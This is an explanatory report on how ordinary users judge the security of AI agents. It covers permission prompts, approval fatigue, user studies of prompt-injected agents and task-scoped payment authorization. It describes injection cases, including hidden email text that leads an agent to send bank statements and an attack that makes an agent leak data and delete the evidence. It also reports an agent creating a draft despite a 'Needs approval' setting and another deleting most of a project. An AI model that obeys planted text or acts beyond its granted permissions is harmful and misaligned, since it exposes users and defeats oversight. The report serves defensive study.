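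Four developers appear in both Zou's survey and Wei and colleagues' attack tests, which allows a rough estimate of how well brand awareness predicts safety. ChatGPT is the best known, followed by Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Claude was the most resistant to attack, followed by Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.1. The better-known name was the safer one in two of the six possible pairs, a validity of 0.33. Six pairs are very few, and Wei and colleagues tested the models inside OpenClaw, not in the companies' own products. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that the more famous of two major developers is the safer choice.

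A familiar name is more useful when the choice is between a major developer and an unknown one. Unknown developers include careless beginners and criminals, so the familiar one is probably the safer choice well over half the time. An account owner can sensibly use the rule "only companies I've heard of" to exclude the worst options, as long as she doesn't then use fame to rank the rest.

Refusing all access to a bank account is easier to defend, because the rule depends mainly on how much she could lose, which she knows. Suppose help with budgeting is worth $5 a month to her and a misused login would cost her $5,000 after any refund. Granting access is worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is below 5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1% a month. She can't tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 1%, so she has good reason to say no. For a calendar of school holidays, the help might be worth $1 a month and a leak might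 cost her $20. The threshold is then 5% a month, so she can say yes without knowing much about the agent.

A user who refuses to give agents access to anything that feels sensitive is following a crude rule, since it would also make her refuse read-only access. The rule works only if her sense of what is sensitive matches what she could lose. Her mailbox can feel routine because she opens it 40 times a day, even if a thief could learn a lot from it.

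A cue can also lose its value once companies learn that it helps sell products. When Penn State announced the credit card experiment, Sundar said that designers could raise trust by making clear that a system is a machine with no human involved, but that they had to do so ethically. An insecure agent can carry that label as easily as a secure one, and a friendlier tone or a busier activity display is easy to add. In 2008 Sundar had argued that teaching young people to ignore surface features would probably be a waste of effort, and that using those features to guide them to accurate judgements would be better. For agents, that would require a cue that insecure products cannot easily copy, such as a seal that a company could display only after outside experts had tried to break into its agent. Even then, many people would probably take the seal to mean that everything was safe, as they do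 with the padlock.

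## How permission prompts shape decisions

The small-business owner relies on trust cues mostly when she decides whether to connect her mailbox. Once the agent is at work, she also has to answer permission prompts. A prompt often leaves out information she needs, and it arrives when she has little reason to stop and look for it, even though a single action should be easier to judge than a whole product.

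### From the agent's action to the click

Suppose the hidden paragraph in the supplier's email has misled her agent, which is about to send the bank statements. The model produces a request to the mail tool with a recipient, subject, body and list of attachments. The software around the model checks her settings, which require approval for sending, and turns the request into a short message with buttons.

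Technical wording in a permission prompt can hide what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user had asked it to replace one word with another in a file. The prompt displayed a chain of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, and it included an option to stop asking about the editing command. Most people other than programmers could not work out what the chain did.

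Even a short, readable prompt can hide the consequences of approving it. Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The owner might see "Reply to supplier, 1 attachment", which is accurate but doesn't show that the attachment is her bank statements or that the agent attached them because of instructions in hidden text.

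The prompt also interrupts the user, who handed over her email so she could do something else. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that a user has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal. To judge an action properly, she must keep track of the agent's plan, know what it has already done and anticipate what could go wrong. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

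Finally, the buttons limit how she can answer. She can click "allow" to finish the reply or "deny" and leave the supplier waiting. She might prefer to send the reply without the attachment, or to ask why it is there, but the prompt offers neither option. When refusing would leave a job undone, people may disable the safeguard altogether. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

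### The smartphone record

Much of the evidence on how the general public handles permission requests comes from Android, Google's phone software. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, reported the first measurements in 2012. At the time, Android listed everything an app could access on the last page before installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. They also interviewed 25 other users in a coffee shop while those users installed an app on their own phones, and didn't tell them that the study was about security.

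In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The share was almost the same in the interviews, where 4 of 24 people looked at the permissions list, 10 knew about it but did not look, and 10 did not know it existed.

Looking at the permissions would not have helped most users much. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers were at least partly right. But some mistakes were serious. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of those asked about it thought it let the app charge their credit card, while 35% correctly chose phone calls.

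Felt and colleagues also asked the interviewees whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 were right, which was no better than guessing. To know that an app couldn't send texts, a person had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending them and notice that it was missing from the app's list. An agent's user has the same difficulty if she has to guess whether a prompt that mentions reading messages also covers sending them.

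Some participants had stopped paying attention to the warnings. Three of the ten who knew about the permission list but ignored it said they used to read it. Another participant had stopped worrying about apps that wanted her location because so many of them did. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings at the time, so people saw them whether or not anything was wrong. The researchers recommended dropping warnings about harmless permissions and explaining the risks of the others instead of naming the part of the phone involved.

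The researchers also saw some hope in the five interviewees who knew about permissions and understood them fairly well, because such people could warn others in app reviews. Reviews can work for an app because it shows everyone the same list of permissions, but they can't work for a prompt about one email in one person's mailbox, which nobody else will see.

Phones later switched to asking users for permission the first time an app tried to access something sensitive. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) investigated whether asking once was enough. The researchers lent 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests by apps for protected data or functions. About 75% of these came when the user had no sign that the app was running. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when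 an app made a sensitive request, explained what the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have blocked the request.

Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 35% of the 423 they reviewed. Their usual reason was that the app did not seem to need the data for what it was doing. People who found the requests more surprising also wanted to block more of them. Participants overall would have blocked 43% of requests from apps they could not see, compared with 29% from visible apps.

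When the survey asked a person twice about the same app and the same permission, the two answers agreed only 51.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 83.5% when the app was also visible both times or hidden both times. "Always allow" buttons on agents could cause problems for the same reason. The owner may click one while watching the agent answer a customer, and the permission will still apply that night when the agent reads mail from strangers. But asking every time would have been impractical on a phone, where Wijesekera and colleagues counted 213 sensitive requests an hour.

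*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded the permission decisions that 1,719 people in ten countries and territories made on their own phones over 30 days. People were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they did not expect as one they did. They refused 15.4% of requests that came without an explanation and 7.1% of those that came with one.

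Explanations may have helped people recognise reasonable requests, or just made them more willing to agree, so the lower figure does not show that their judgement improved. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research that found many explanations in Android apps were incorrect. An agent's explanation can also be wrong if the model writing it has been misled.

Refusing unexpected requests is a sensible rule that should catch some overreach, such as an agent trying to open a folder unrelated to the task. It is less useful against an attacker who has made the harmful action look routine.

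### Why people stop reading

People respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, which is called habituation. When this happens with an agent's permission prompts, it causes approval fatigue. Suppose that 1 in 200 of an agent's requests is harmful. A user who always clicks "allow" is right 199 times out of 200, and each click gets the task moving again. She has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful requests in her first 100 prompts, and if she does approve one, she may never find out.

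A user who reads every permission prompt carefully can make fewer correct decisions than one who allows everything. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user might stop 4 of the harmful ones but mistakenly refuse 2% of the safe ones. She would make about 979 correct decisions, while a user who allows everything would make 995. Careful reading is still the better policy if a harmful action is more than about five times as bad for her as a needless refusal, ignoring the time she spends reading. At 15 seconds a prompt, reading all 1,000 takes more than four hours.

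### What programmers approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if only 1 in 200 were harmful. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude proposes how to approach a task. Those rejections show that users are willing to say no, but a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

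In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, an outside company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But most testers missed the dangerous command even near the start, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. They may have been more careless than they would be at home, because the test environment contained none of their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it was replacing prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

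Many programmers have chosen to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had either used the mode that turns prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31, with some reports involving both. The researchers argue that people approve everything in advance because the prompts are numerous and hard to understand.

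The counts show how approval fails, but the figure of 80 out of 290 can't be used to estimate how often it fails or how risky it is to turn prompts off, because people publish disasters and seldom mention the thousands of automatic approvals that did no harm. Most reports also had causes unrelated to the user's approval. The model's own behaviour contributed to 168, and the software around it to 218.

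All of these agent figures come from programming tools, and they apply only partly to lay users. A coding agent may ask for approval hundreds of times in a session, which an agent that books restaurants does not need to do. A coding agent's prompts are also harder to understand than "Send this email to Dana?" But programmers know what commands can do and often keep earlier versions of their files, so they should be better at spotting a dangerous technical request and recovering from it. Lay users would probably do no better with prompts of that kind. Lay users also tire of prompts, as the Android users who stopped reading permissions show, but there is no reason to expect the same 97% or 5% among people who use an agent for email.

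### Frequent prompts or hidden review

If people can't read every prompt, agent makers can let software answer some of them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined how five commercial agents divided this work between the user and an automated reviewer. In May and June 2026, they set up each agent in a clean environment and gave the chatbots a test Gmail account and the desktop agents a folder. They tried tasks such as drafting and sending an email under every available setting, then withdrew permission to see whether the agent lost access.

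| Agent | How it handled approval | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that needed permission | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser | Approve or refuse actions such as opening Gmail |
| Claude | Asked, but sometimes let an automated reviewer decide | Turn the automated reviewer off |
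| Claude Cowork, for office tasks | Asked | Withdraw a permission from a session that already had it |
| Codex | Asked, with automated review as an option | Choose automated review for some tools only |

Michael and Roesner concluded that these products tended towards two extremes, either prompting users frequently or relying on automated review that users could barely see or control. In the most troubling example, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the permission to create drafts was set to "Needs approval". A technical log recorded that no approval was required, and Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

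Someone who chooses "Needs approval" wants to be asked, and if the agent sometimes doesn't ask, she can't assume that no prompt means nothing has happened. A draft does little harm, since the user can delete it, and many people would gladly skip that prompt. The tests covered only two companies, whose products change quickly, and the researchers could not inspect their software.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems, nearly all from academic papers, and found many ideas for avoiding this choice. Twelve reduced the work of setting rules, for example by letting users write them in ordinary language or by predicting them from the task. Twelve enforced the rules with conventional software or the user's answers instead of relying on a model. Eleven gave the rules a precise formal basis, but no system did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later,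 and most of the commercial agents handled this better.

Since then, Anthropic has moved further towards automated review. In October 2026 it announced that the check it had built for Claude Code would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another approach. This will spare lay users many prompts, but they will depend more on decisions they don't see.

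### When a prompt is worth the interruption

A prompt gives the user a chance to stop an action before it happens, which matters most when nobody can undo it. Of the cases in Zhong and colleagues' study where the outcome was known, 40% involved some permanent loss. The researchers' own design still uses some prompts. It lets a coding agent change files freely in a holding area, where the user can review or discard the changes at the end, but it asks before the agent reads something sensitive, because a leaked secret, like a sent email, can't be taken back. On 112 routine tasks, agents using this design succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

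The user also knows things that an automated reviewer does not. An early version of Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. An account owner would know at once whether she had asked to have her bank statements sent to a new accountant. Anthropic conceded that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

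But few people review that carefully, and a prompt adds little protection if nobody reads it. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers had stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through.

Asking users for permission less often can give them more reason to read each prompt. Suppose a filter approves 90% of the safe requests and passes everything else to the user. If 5 in 1,000 requests are harmful and the filter approves none of them, the user sees about 105 prompts instead of 1,000, and always clicking "allow" is wrong about 1 time in 21 instead of 1 in 200. The benefit depends on the filter, because the user never sees a harmful request that it approves. Standing rules such as "never delete" can also reduce the number of prompts, and researchers have compared the two approaches in an experiment.

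Mitchell and colleagues warn that asking people to intervene too rarely is also risky, because they lose track of what the system is doing and may be poorly prepared when a prompt finally appears. The researchers recommend adding friction at chosen moments and helping users catch up on what the agent has done. Wijesekera and colleagues' results suggest that one such moment is when circumstances have changed since an earlier approval.

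For example, the owner could get a prompt when the agent is about to send an attachment to an address she has never written to. The prompt could show the full address, identify the file as her March bank statement and let her send the reply without it. She would not need to know about prompt injection to see that something was wrong. The prompt would help less if the attacker had taken over the supplier's real email account, because she would recognize the address.

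## Whether users notice a hijacked agent

A user who has given an agent too much access, or approved a request she should have refused, could still limit the damage if she noticed the agent misbehaving and stopped it. The main test of whether people notice is *Are You Sure?*, in which Xinfeng Li and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific and gave them agents already compromised by an attack.

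### Nine tasks with something wrong

The researchers built HAT-Lab, a simulated workspace where participants did ordinary office work with an agent's help. It had a working email client, CVs to download and a complete set of program files. Participants received a role and a goal, such as acting as a hiring manager and choosing the best candidate, and chatted with an agent made for that task. A tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the work, and the researchers did not officially disclose the attacks until a debriefing at the end.

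Each participant did one of three sets of tasks in a session of about 40 minutes.

| Set | Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert made the agent spell "University" as "Universität" |
| 1 | Choose a job candidate | Hidden text in a CV inflated one candidate's qualifications |
| 1 | Compare ways to travel | A ride service's description told the agent to add $10 to a competitor's price |
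| 2 | Write a medical report | Hidden text in a questionnaire made a patient's depression score dangerously high |
| 2 | Get advice on a software package | A planted guide led the agent to recommend a malicious package |
| 2 | Assess an applicant's code | A planted comment distorted the agent's evaluation |
| 3 | Book a health appointment, then a flight | The agent put details of heart surgery in the flight booking |
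| 3 | Review and answer email | A message made the agent send personal data to an attacker and delete the evidence |
| 3 | Answer a question from the web | A malicious page made the agent turn off its search tool and invent its sources |

Participants also saw one of three warnings, and no group went without one. The weakest was a disclaimer shown once, at the start. The second was a persistent reminder, with a small icon and a line of warning beside every answer from the agent. The strongest was an alert that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

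A questionnaire then asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, but counted an attack as correctly identified only if the participant could also describe how it worked.

### How often people noticed

Participants reported something odd in 8.6% of answers with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert, even though the alert forced them to stop and respond. Correct identification rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of users confirmed seeing the disclaimer, so the disclaimer group probably behaved much as people would with no warning.

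The researchers describe these figures as shares of participants, but they seem to be shares of tasks. The paper gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in its description of the random assignment, but 183, 60 and 60 in its results. Only the second set reproduces the percentages, and only if each person is counted three times, once per task. Participants would then have noticed something in 47 of 549 tasks with the disclaimer, 36 of 180 with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert. The total would be 128 of 909, or 14.1%, which matches the overall figure the researchers report. Elsewhere they report that 85 people, or 28% of the sample, noticed an attack. The claim that only 8.6% of users notice is therefore too low as a statement about people, although participants who noticed only one of their three attacks still missed the other two.

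The mismatch also weakens the comparison between warnings. Random assignment to three equal groups would probably have made the groups similar at the start, but the researchers do not explain why the groups had 183, 60 and 60 people. If they recruited some people later, part of the difference in results could come from who was in each group. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the disclaimer and the alert, but it could easily explain the gap between the reminder and the alert, since a gap that large would appear about one time in four even if the two worked equally well. So there is fairly good evidence that a disclaimer is nearly useless, but only weak evidence that interrupting people makes them notice more than a steady reminder does.

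The questionnaire may have affected the results too. The sample questionnaire for the cover-letter task includes a question about whether the participant noticed anything and, two questions later, a statement that one letter contained manipulated content. If participants filled it in before their next task, they were on guard from then on, and unsuspecting users would notice even less than they did. If they filled in every questionnaire at the end, some may have forgotten what they saw.

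### Where the alert helped

The alert made a big difference in some tasks and little in others.

| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Compare ways to travel | 7.9% | 15% |
| Review and answer email | 9.3% | 15% |

According to the researchers, an alert helps when checking is easy. Someone who rereads a cover letter can find a German word in an English sentence, and someone who looks up an invented source will not find it. But a participant could not discover that the agent had added $10 to a fare without knowing the real fare, which the agent was supposed to provide. In the email task, the agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so a participant who checked might have found nothing.

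This explanation makes sense, but the researchers inferred it from the results and did not measure how much effort checking took. Each task had only about 20 people in the alert group, so 15% is about three people and 50% is about ten. The email result is still discouraging for the small-business owner, whose agent does that task every morning.

### Confidence and expertise

Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants were very or extremely confident that they could spot problems in an AI system's output. Highly confident participants noticed 8.0% of attacks and the others 8.9%, a difference well within chance. One likely reason is that people judge their ability by the mistakes they have caught, and nobody tells them about the ones they missed. They may also be good at a different kind of checking. One participant trusted the AI "to get the logic right" and looked only for simple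 syntax errors, which would not catch a manipulated CV.

Confidence in a particular piece of finished work is not a much better guide, at least among programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with Python skills work with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher for the one they caught.

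*Are You Sure?* also reports an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced IT or coding experience noticed fewer attacks than other participants with every kind of warning: 6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. The paper suggests that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and assume that it is working honestly.

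The numbers are too small to support this. The combined figures are 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) for the professionals and 84 of 552 (15.2%) for everyone else. The researchers report no significance test, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in five. The alert group contained only 21 professionals. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, skill clearly seemed to help, with beginners fixing 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Finding a bug is different from detecting an attack, so the two results could both be true, but neither gives lay users reason to think that knowing less protects them.

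Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000, but the researchers tested ten traits and ratings, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. Participants aged 35 or over noticed 5.5% of attacks, compared with 9.4% for younger ones. It is hard to tell from these results how a 55-year-old shop owner without a degree would do, because 70% of participants were under 35, 89% had a degree and half used AI systems every day.

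### Warnings that raise trust

Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted AI systems more. An IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them, much as web users took the padlock as a sign that a site was trustworthy.

The ratings for pleasantness fit this account. In the alert group, participants who missed the attacks rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 on average, while those who noticed one rated it 3.96. The alert had failed to protect the participants with the higher average rating, although the researchers argue that people value an interruption that protects them.

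The effect on trust is less certain than the rates of noticing, because the researchers show it in a chart but report no statistical test of it. Every participant also saw some kind of warning, so we can't tell how much trust would have risen after 40 pleasant minutes with a helpful agent and no warning. It might have risen a good deal. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), participants' trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5 after one guided session with a scam-warning tool, and nobody's rating fell. The tool's developers called that uniformity suspicious and noted that they had no control group.

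In *When AI Persuades* (2026), participants' trust in an AI system declined slightly as they repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and recovered after a run of honest ones. This suggests one reason a warning can backfire. A user who sees the warning, checks and finds nothing wrong has apparent evidence that the agent is safe and the safeguard works.

### Six thinking patterns

From participants' comments, the HAT-Lab researchers drew six patterns of thinking that they believe lead people to miss attacks.

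| Pattern | What the user does | Main evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Task-focused tunnelling | Concentrates on the job and has no attention left for risks | Comments, and how few people saw the disclaimer |
| Partial verification | Checks the first few results and trusts the rest | A student's description of doing this |
| Utility override | Accepts a risk because the agent is so useful | Comments praising the time saved |
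| Transparency preference | Takes a warning as a sign of a good system | Comments, and the reported rise in trust |
| Algorithmic adherence | Assumes that an agent that performs well is also safe | Comments, and the doubtful comparison with experts |
| Vigilance degradation | Checks less after good experiences | A teacher's remark that double-checking had proved unnecessary |

The comments show that some people think in these ways, but not how many do, or that this thinking caused them to miss an attack. The researchers also propose that the patterns build on one another: people who find an agent useful check it less, and finally surrender their judgement to it completely. They illustrate this sequence with separate remarks and did not follow anyone through it.

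Other experiments support some of these patterns. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested tunnelling with web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for instance through pre-ticked consent boxes. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight more. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they watched and 59% of those they did themselves. The difference is small, but the participants' explanations are consistent with it. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one "did not even see other ones".

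The best support for partial verification comes from another small experiment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company, all with some experience of agents, to judge an agent's answers. The employees often checked the parts where it was easy to tell right from wrong, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Vigilance degradation is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' warning that people lose track of systems that rarely require their intervention, but three tasks in one session cannot show whether vigilance declines over time.

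Utility override has the least supporting evidence. The researchers argue that people knew which tasks were risky but did not act more safely. They base this on the medical attack, which participants rated 4.33 out of 5 for severity but noticed in only 7.3% of cases. However, the severity question in the sample questionnaire describes the attack, so a participant could learn from the question that a manipulated diagnosis is serious without having thought about that during the task.

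The same timing problem affects the study's explanation of what protects people, a "security mindset". Participants who put little trust in the agent's output noticed 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for the rest. But they rated their trust after the task, so noticing something odd may have lowered it. The results for trust measured before the task are mixed. People who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust on average, but participants with low initial trust noticed 8.2% of attacks and those with high initial trust noticed 8.3%. A bad experience with AI before the study is a better candidate for what protects people, since participants who had, or possibly had, such an experience noticed 9.5% of attacks and the others 5.0%.

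### False alarms

Every task that participants did in HAT-Lab had something wrong with it, so no report of something odd could be a false alarm. A person who answered "unsure" every time would have had a perfect score for noticing. The study therefore cannot show how much the warnings helped people tell a hijacked agent from a sound one and how much they just made people more suspicious. The identification figures suggest some real improvement. About a third of the reports of something odd included a correct explanation in the disclaimer group (15 of 47), compared with more than two thirds in the alert group (31 of 45), though an alert that hinted at the problem would also have made it easier to explain.

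Because every task contained an attack, the alert could hardly be wrong, an advantage a real alert would lack. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied a kind of detector that takes little compute and checks a model's internal activity for signs of an attack. Standard versions raised false alarms on 41% to 80% of conversations without an injection. Better training data cut this to between 4% and 27%.

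Even a 4% false alarm rate would be a lot for a user reading her own alerts. Suppose one in 1,000 of the messages her agent reads contains an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 4% of harmless messages. For every 1,000 messages, she would get about 41 alerts, 40 of them false. She would soon stop reading them, as people do with permission prompts. Developers can avoid some of these false alerts by sending flagged messages to a slower automated check first, which is how Kale and Vishwanath expect such detectors to work.

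Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants judge both correct and wrong answers from an agent, using either an ordinary log of its steps or a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 72.9% with the log and 77.1% with the clearer display. The detailed results imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, but rejected two correct answers with the log and none with the clearer display. A test with only wrong answers would therefore have shown no difference in accuracy. The clearer display also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the log.

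### From noticing to acting

Noticing an attack helps only if the user acts on it. *Are You Sure?* relied on participants' reports and did not measure whether they stopped the agent or refused its work. No replication seems to have appeared, but two smaller experiments examined what people did.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people who were not cybersecurity professionals set up a work laptop with advice from a chatbot. The advice was mostly sound for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a chatbot trained to recommend things like three-letter passwords and disabling the screen lock. Eight participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and none reported suspecting a deception.

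Participants distrusted the bad advice in 17 of 28 recorded cases, compared with 8 of 42 for the good advice. Some followed the bad advice anyway. One person who doubted the password advice still chose a password made from the names of an acquaintance and a pet. Another, who had never configured a firewall, followed the firewall instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Participants could not look anything up online, so they depended on the chatbot more than they would have at home.

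Tang and colleagues found the reverse, that people can avoid harm without noticing what caused it. When participants supervised the agent, they avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than when they worked alone. They always avoided four kinds either way, and avoided two less often. With pre-selected settings, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Participants often ended the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They lost nothing by stopping in an experiment, and some of the improvement was due to Operator, the most resistant of the six agents the researchers tested. Still, "stop if it does something I didn't expect" is a rule that a user can follow without knowledge of security. It works only for actions she can see, so it wouldn't help if the agent carried out a theft and deleted the evidence while she was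 serving a customer.

In HAT-Lab's reminder and alert groups, more than 90% of the participants who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers conclude that people could learn from simulated attacks, as pilots do in a flight simulator. This may be right, but participants stated their intentions at the end of a session full of attacks, and nobody checked what they did later.

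In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single task with correct code came in between. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. Their success rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, although practice could account for part of that. The counts are small, but one good result may be enough to undo the caution that a failure produces, and lay users mostly see good results from a working agent.

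## How task-based permissions work

Few people notice when an agent has gone wrong, so it matters what the agent can do unsupervised. One way to limit this is to have users grant permission for a task they understand, such as paying a bill, instead of for a technical capability. But designers can mean several things by task-based permissions, and some versions don't reduce what the agent can do.

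### One bill, four kinds of permission

Suppose the small-business owner tells her agent to pay this month's $142 electricity bill. The agent needs to use her bank account, and there are four ways to handle that.

| Approach | What the owner sees or sets | What a misled agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the permission | "Let your agent pay this month's electricity bill?" | Make any transfer |
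| Giving a reason | "Allow transfers from your account? Your agent needs this to pay your electricity bill." | Make any transfer |
| Setting a standing rule | "Ask me before any payment over $200" | Make any number of transfers of up to $200 |
| Task-scoped authorization | "Pay this month's electricity bill" | Pay the bill, but nothing else without her approval |

Rewording replaces a technical label, such as "initiate transfers", with the name of the job. The new label is easier to understand but less accurate if the permission behind it still covers every transfer. Giving a reason still shows the owner the actual permission, but the agent is not restricted to that reason once she has agreed. Either change may affect her decision without changing what the agent can do afterwards.

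A standing rule covers later actions that have a certain consequence, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things or reading private data, including in tasks the owner has not thought of yet. The limit it sets can be loose even when software outside the model enforces it. Under a cap of $200 per payment, a misled agent could send a thief ten payments of $199. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $500 cap, which should not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

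Task-scoped authorization limits the agent to the operations one stated task requires. Here the bank would accept a $142 payment to the electricity company and reject anything else. The owner could also set a standing rule, which would still protect her if she approved a badly worded task.

### A right to transfer and a right to pay one bill

App connectors commonly use a standard called OAuth. An OAuth permission, or scope, usually covers a kind of action, such as making transfers, without specifying the payee, amount or date. When an account owner wants an agent to pay one bill, the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and she has to agree or abandon the task. The bank doesn't learn which payment she had in mind, so the same permission would also let the agent follow a planted instruction to send $2,000 to a stranger next week.

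More detailed permissions would not be enough. A bank with a separate permission for every combination of 50 payees, 20 ranges of amounts and 31 dates would need 31,000 of them, and the agent could still pay the wrong amount within a range. An extension to OAuth can carry exact values, but then every payment needs its own permission. The owner may not know those values when she makes the request, for example if the amount is on an unopened bill.

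### From a sentence to an enforced limit

Sharma and colleagues designed a system called PAuth that uses the owner's request as the permission. They assumed an attacker might control the agent completely, so each company that holds an account independently works out what the task requires. For example, an owner whose bank and electricity company both support PAuth might write, "Pay this month's electricity bill from my business account on the 15th."

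1. The bank interprets the request. The owner has signed the text digitally, so the agent cannot alter it. A language model at the bank translates it into a short program. This model sees only the request and a list of available functions, so text planted in an email cannot reach it.
2. Ordinary software derives the operation the bank should expect, which the researchers call a slice. In this case it is a transfer to the electricity company on the 15th, for whatever amount the company gives as this month's bill.
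3. The bank checks each action. The agent gets the figure of $142 from the electricity company in a signed "envelope" that records where it came from. When the agent requests the transfer, the bank verifies the signature, works out the amount again and compares every detail.
4. The bank asks about anything that does not match. If the agent requests $143, or names another payee, the bank holds the payment and asks the owner about it specifically.
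5. The access ends with the task, so the agent keeps no general right to make transfers.

Checking each action is not enough to end an agent's access, and *CreepScope* (2026) treats the two as separate properties. A second transfer of $142 on the 15th would fit the same description as the first, so the bank also has to record that the agent has already paid. Sharma and colleagues similarly leave it to the bank to stop an agent from reusing an approved request in another session.

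The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks with simulated services, including a bank and a shop. They also made 634 improper requests, for example by changing the payee, using a function the task did not need or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. It let 71 of the tasks through as written and asked the user about the other 29, which left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere. One task, for instance, was to update next month's rent payment, but the wording didn't include the new amount. After the researchers filled in such gaps, PAuth let all 100 tasks through.

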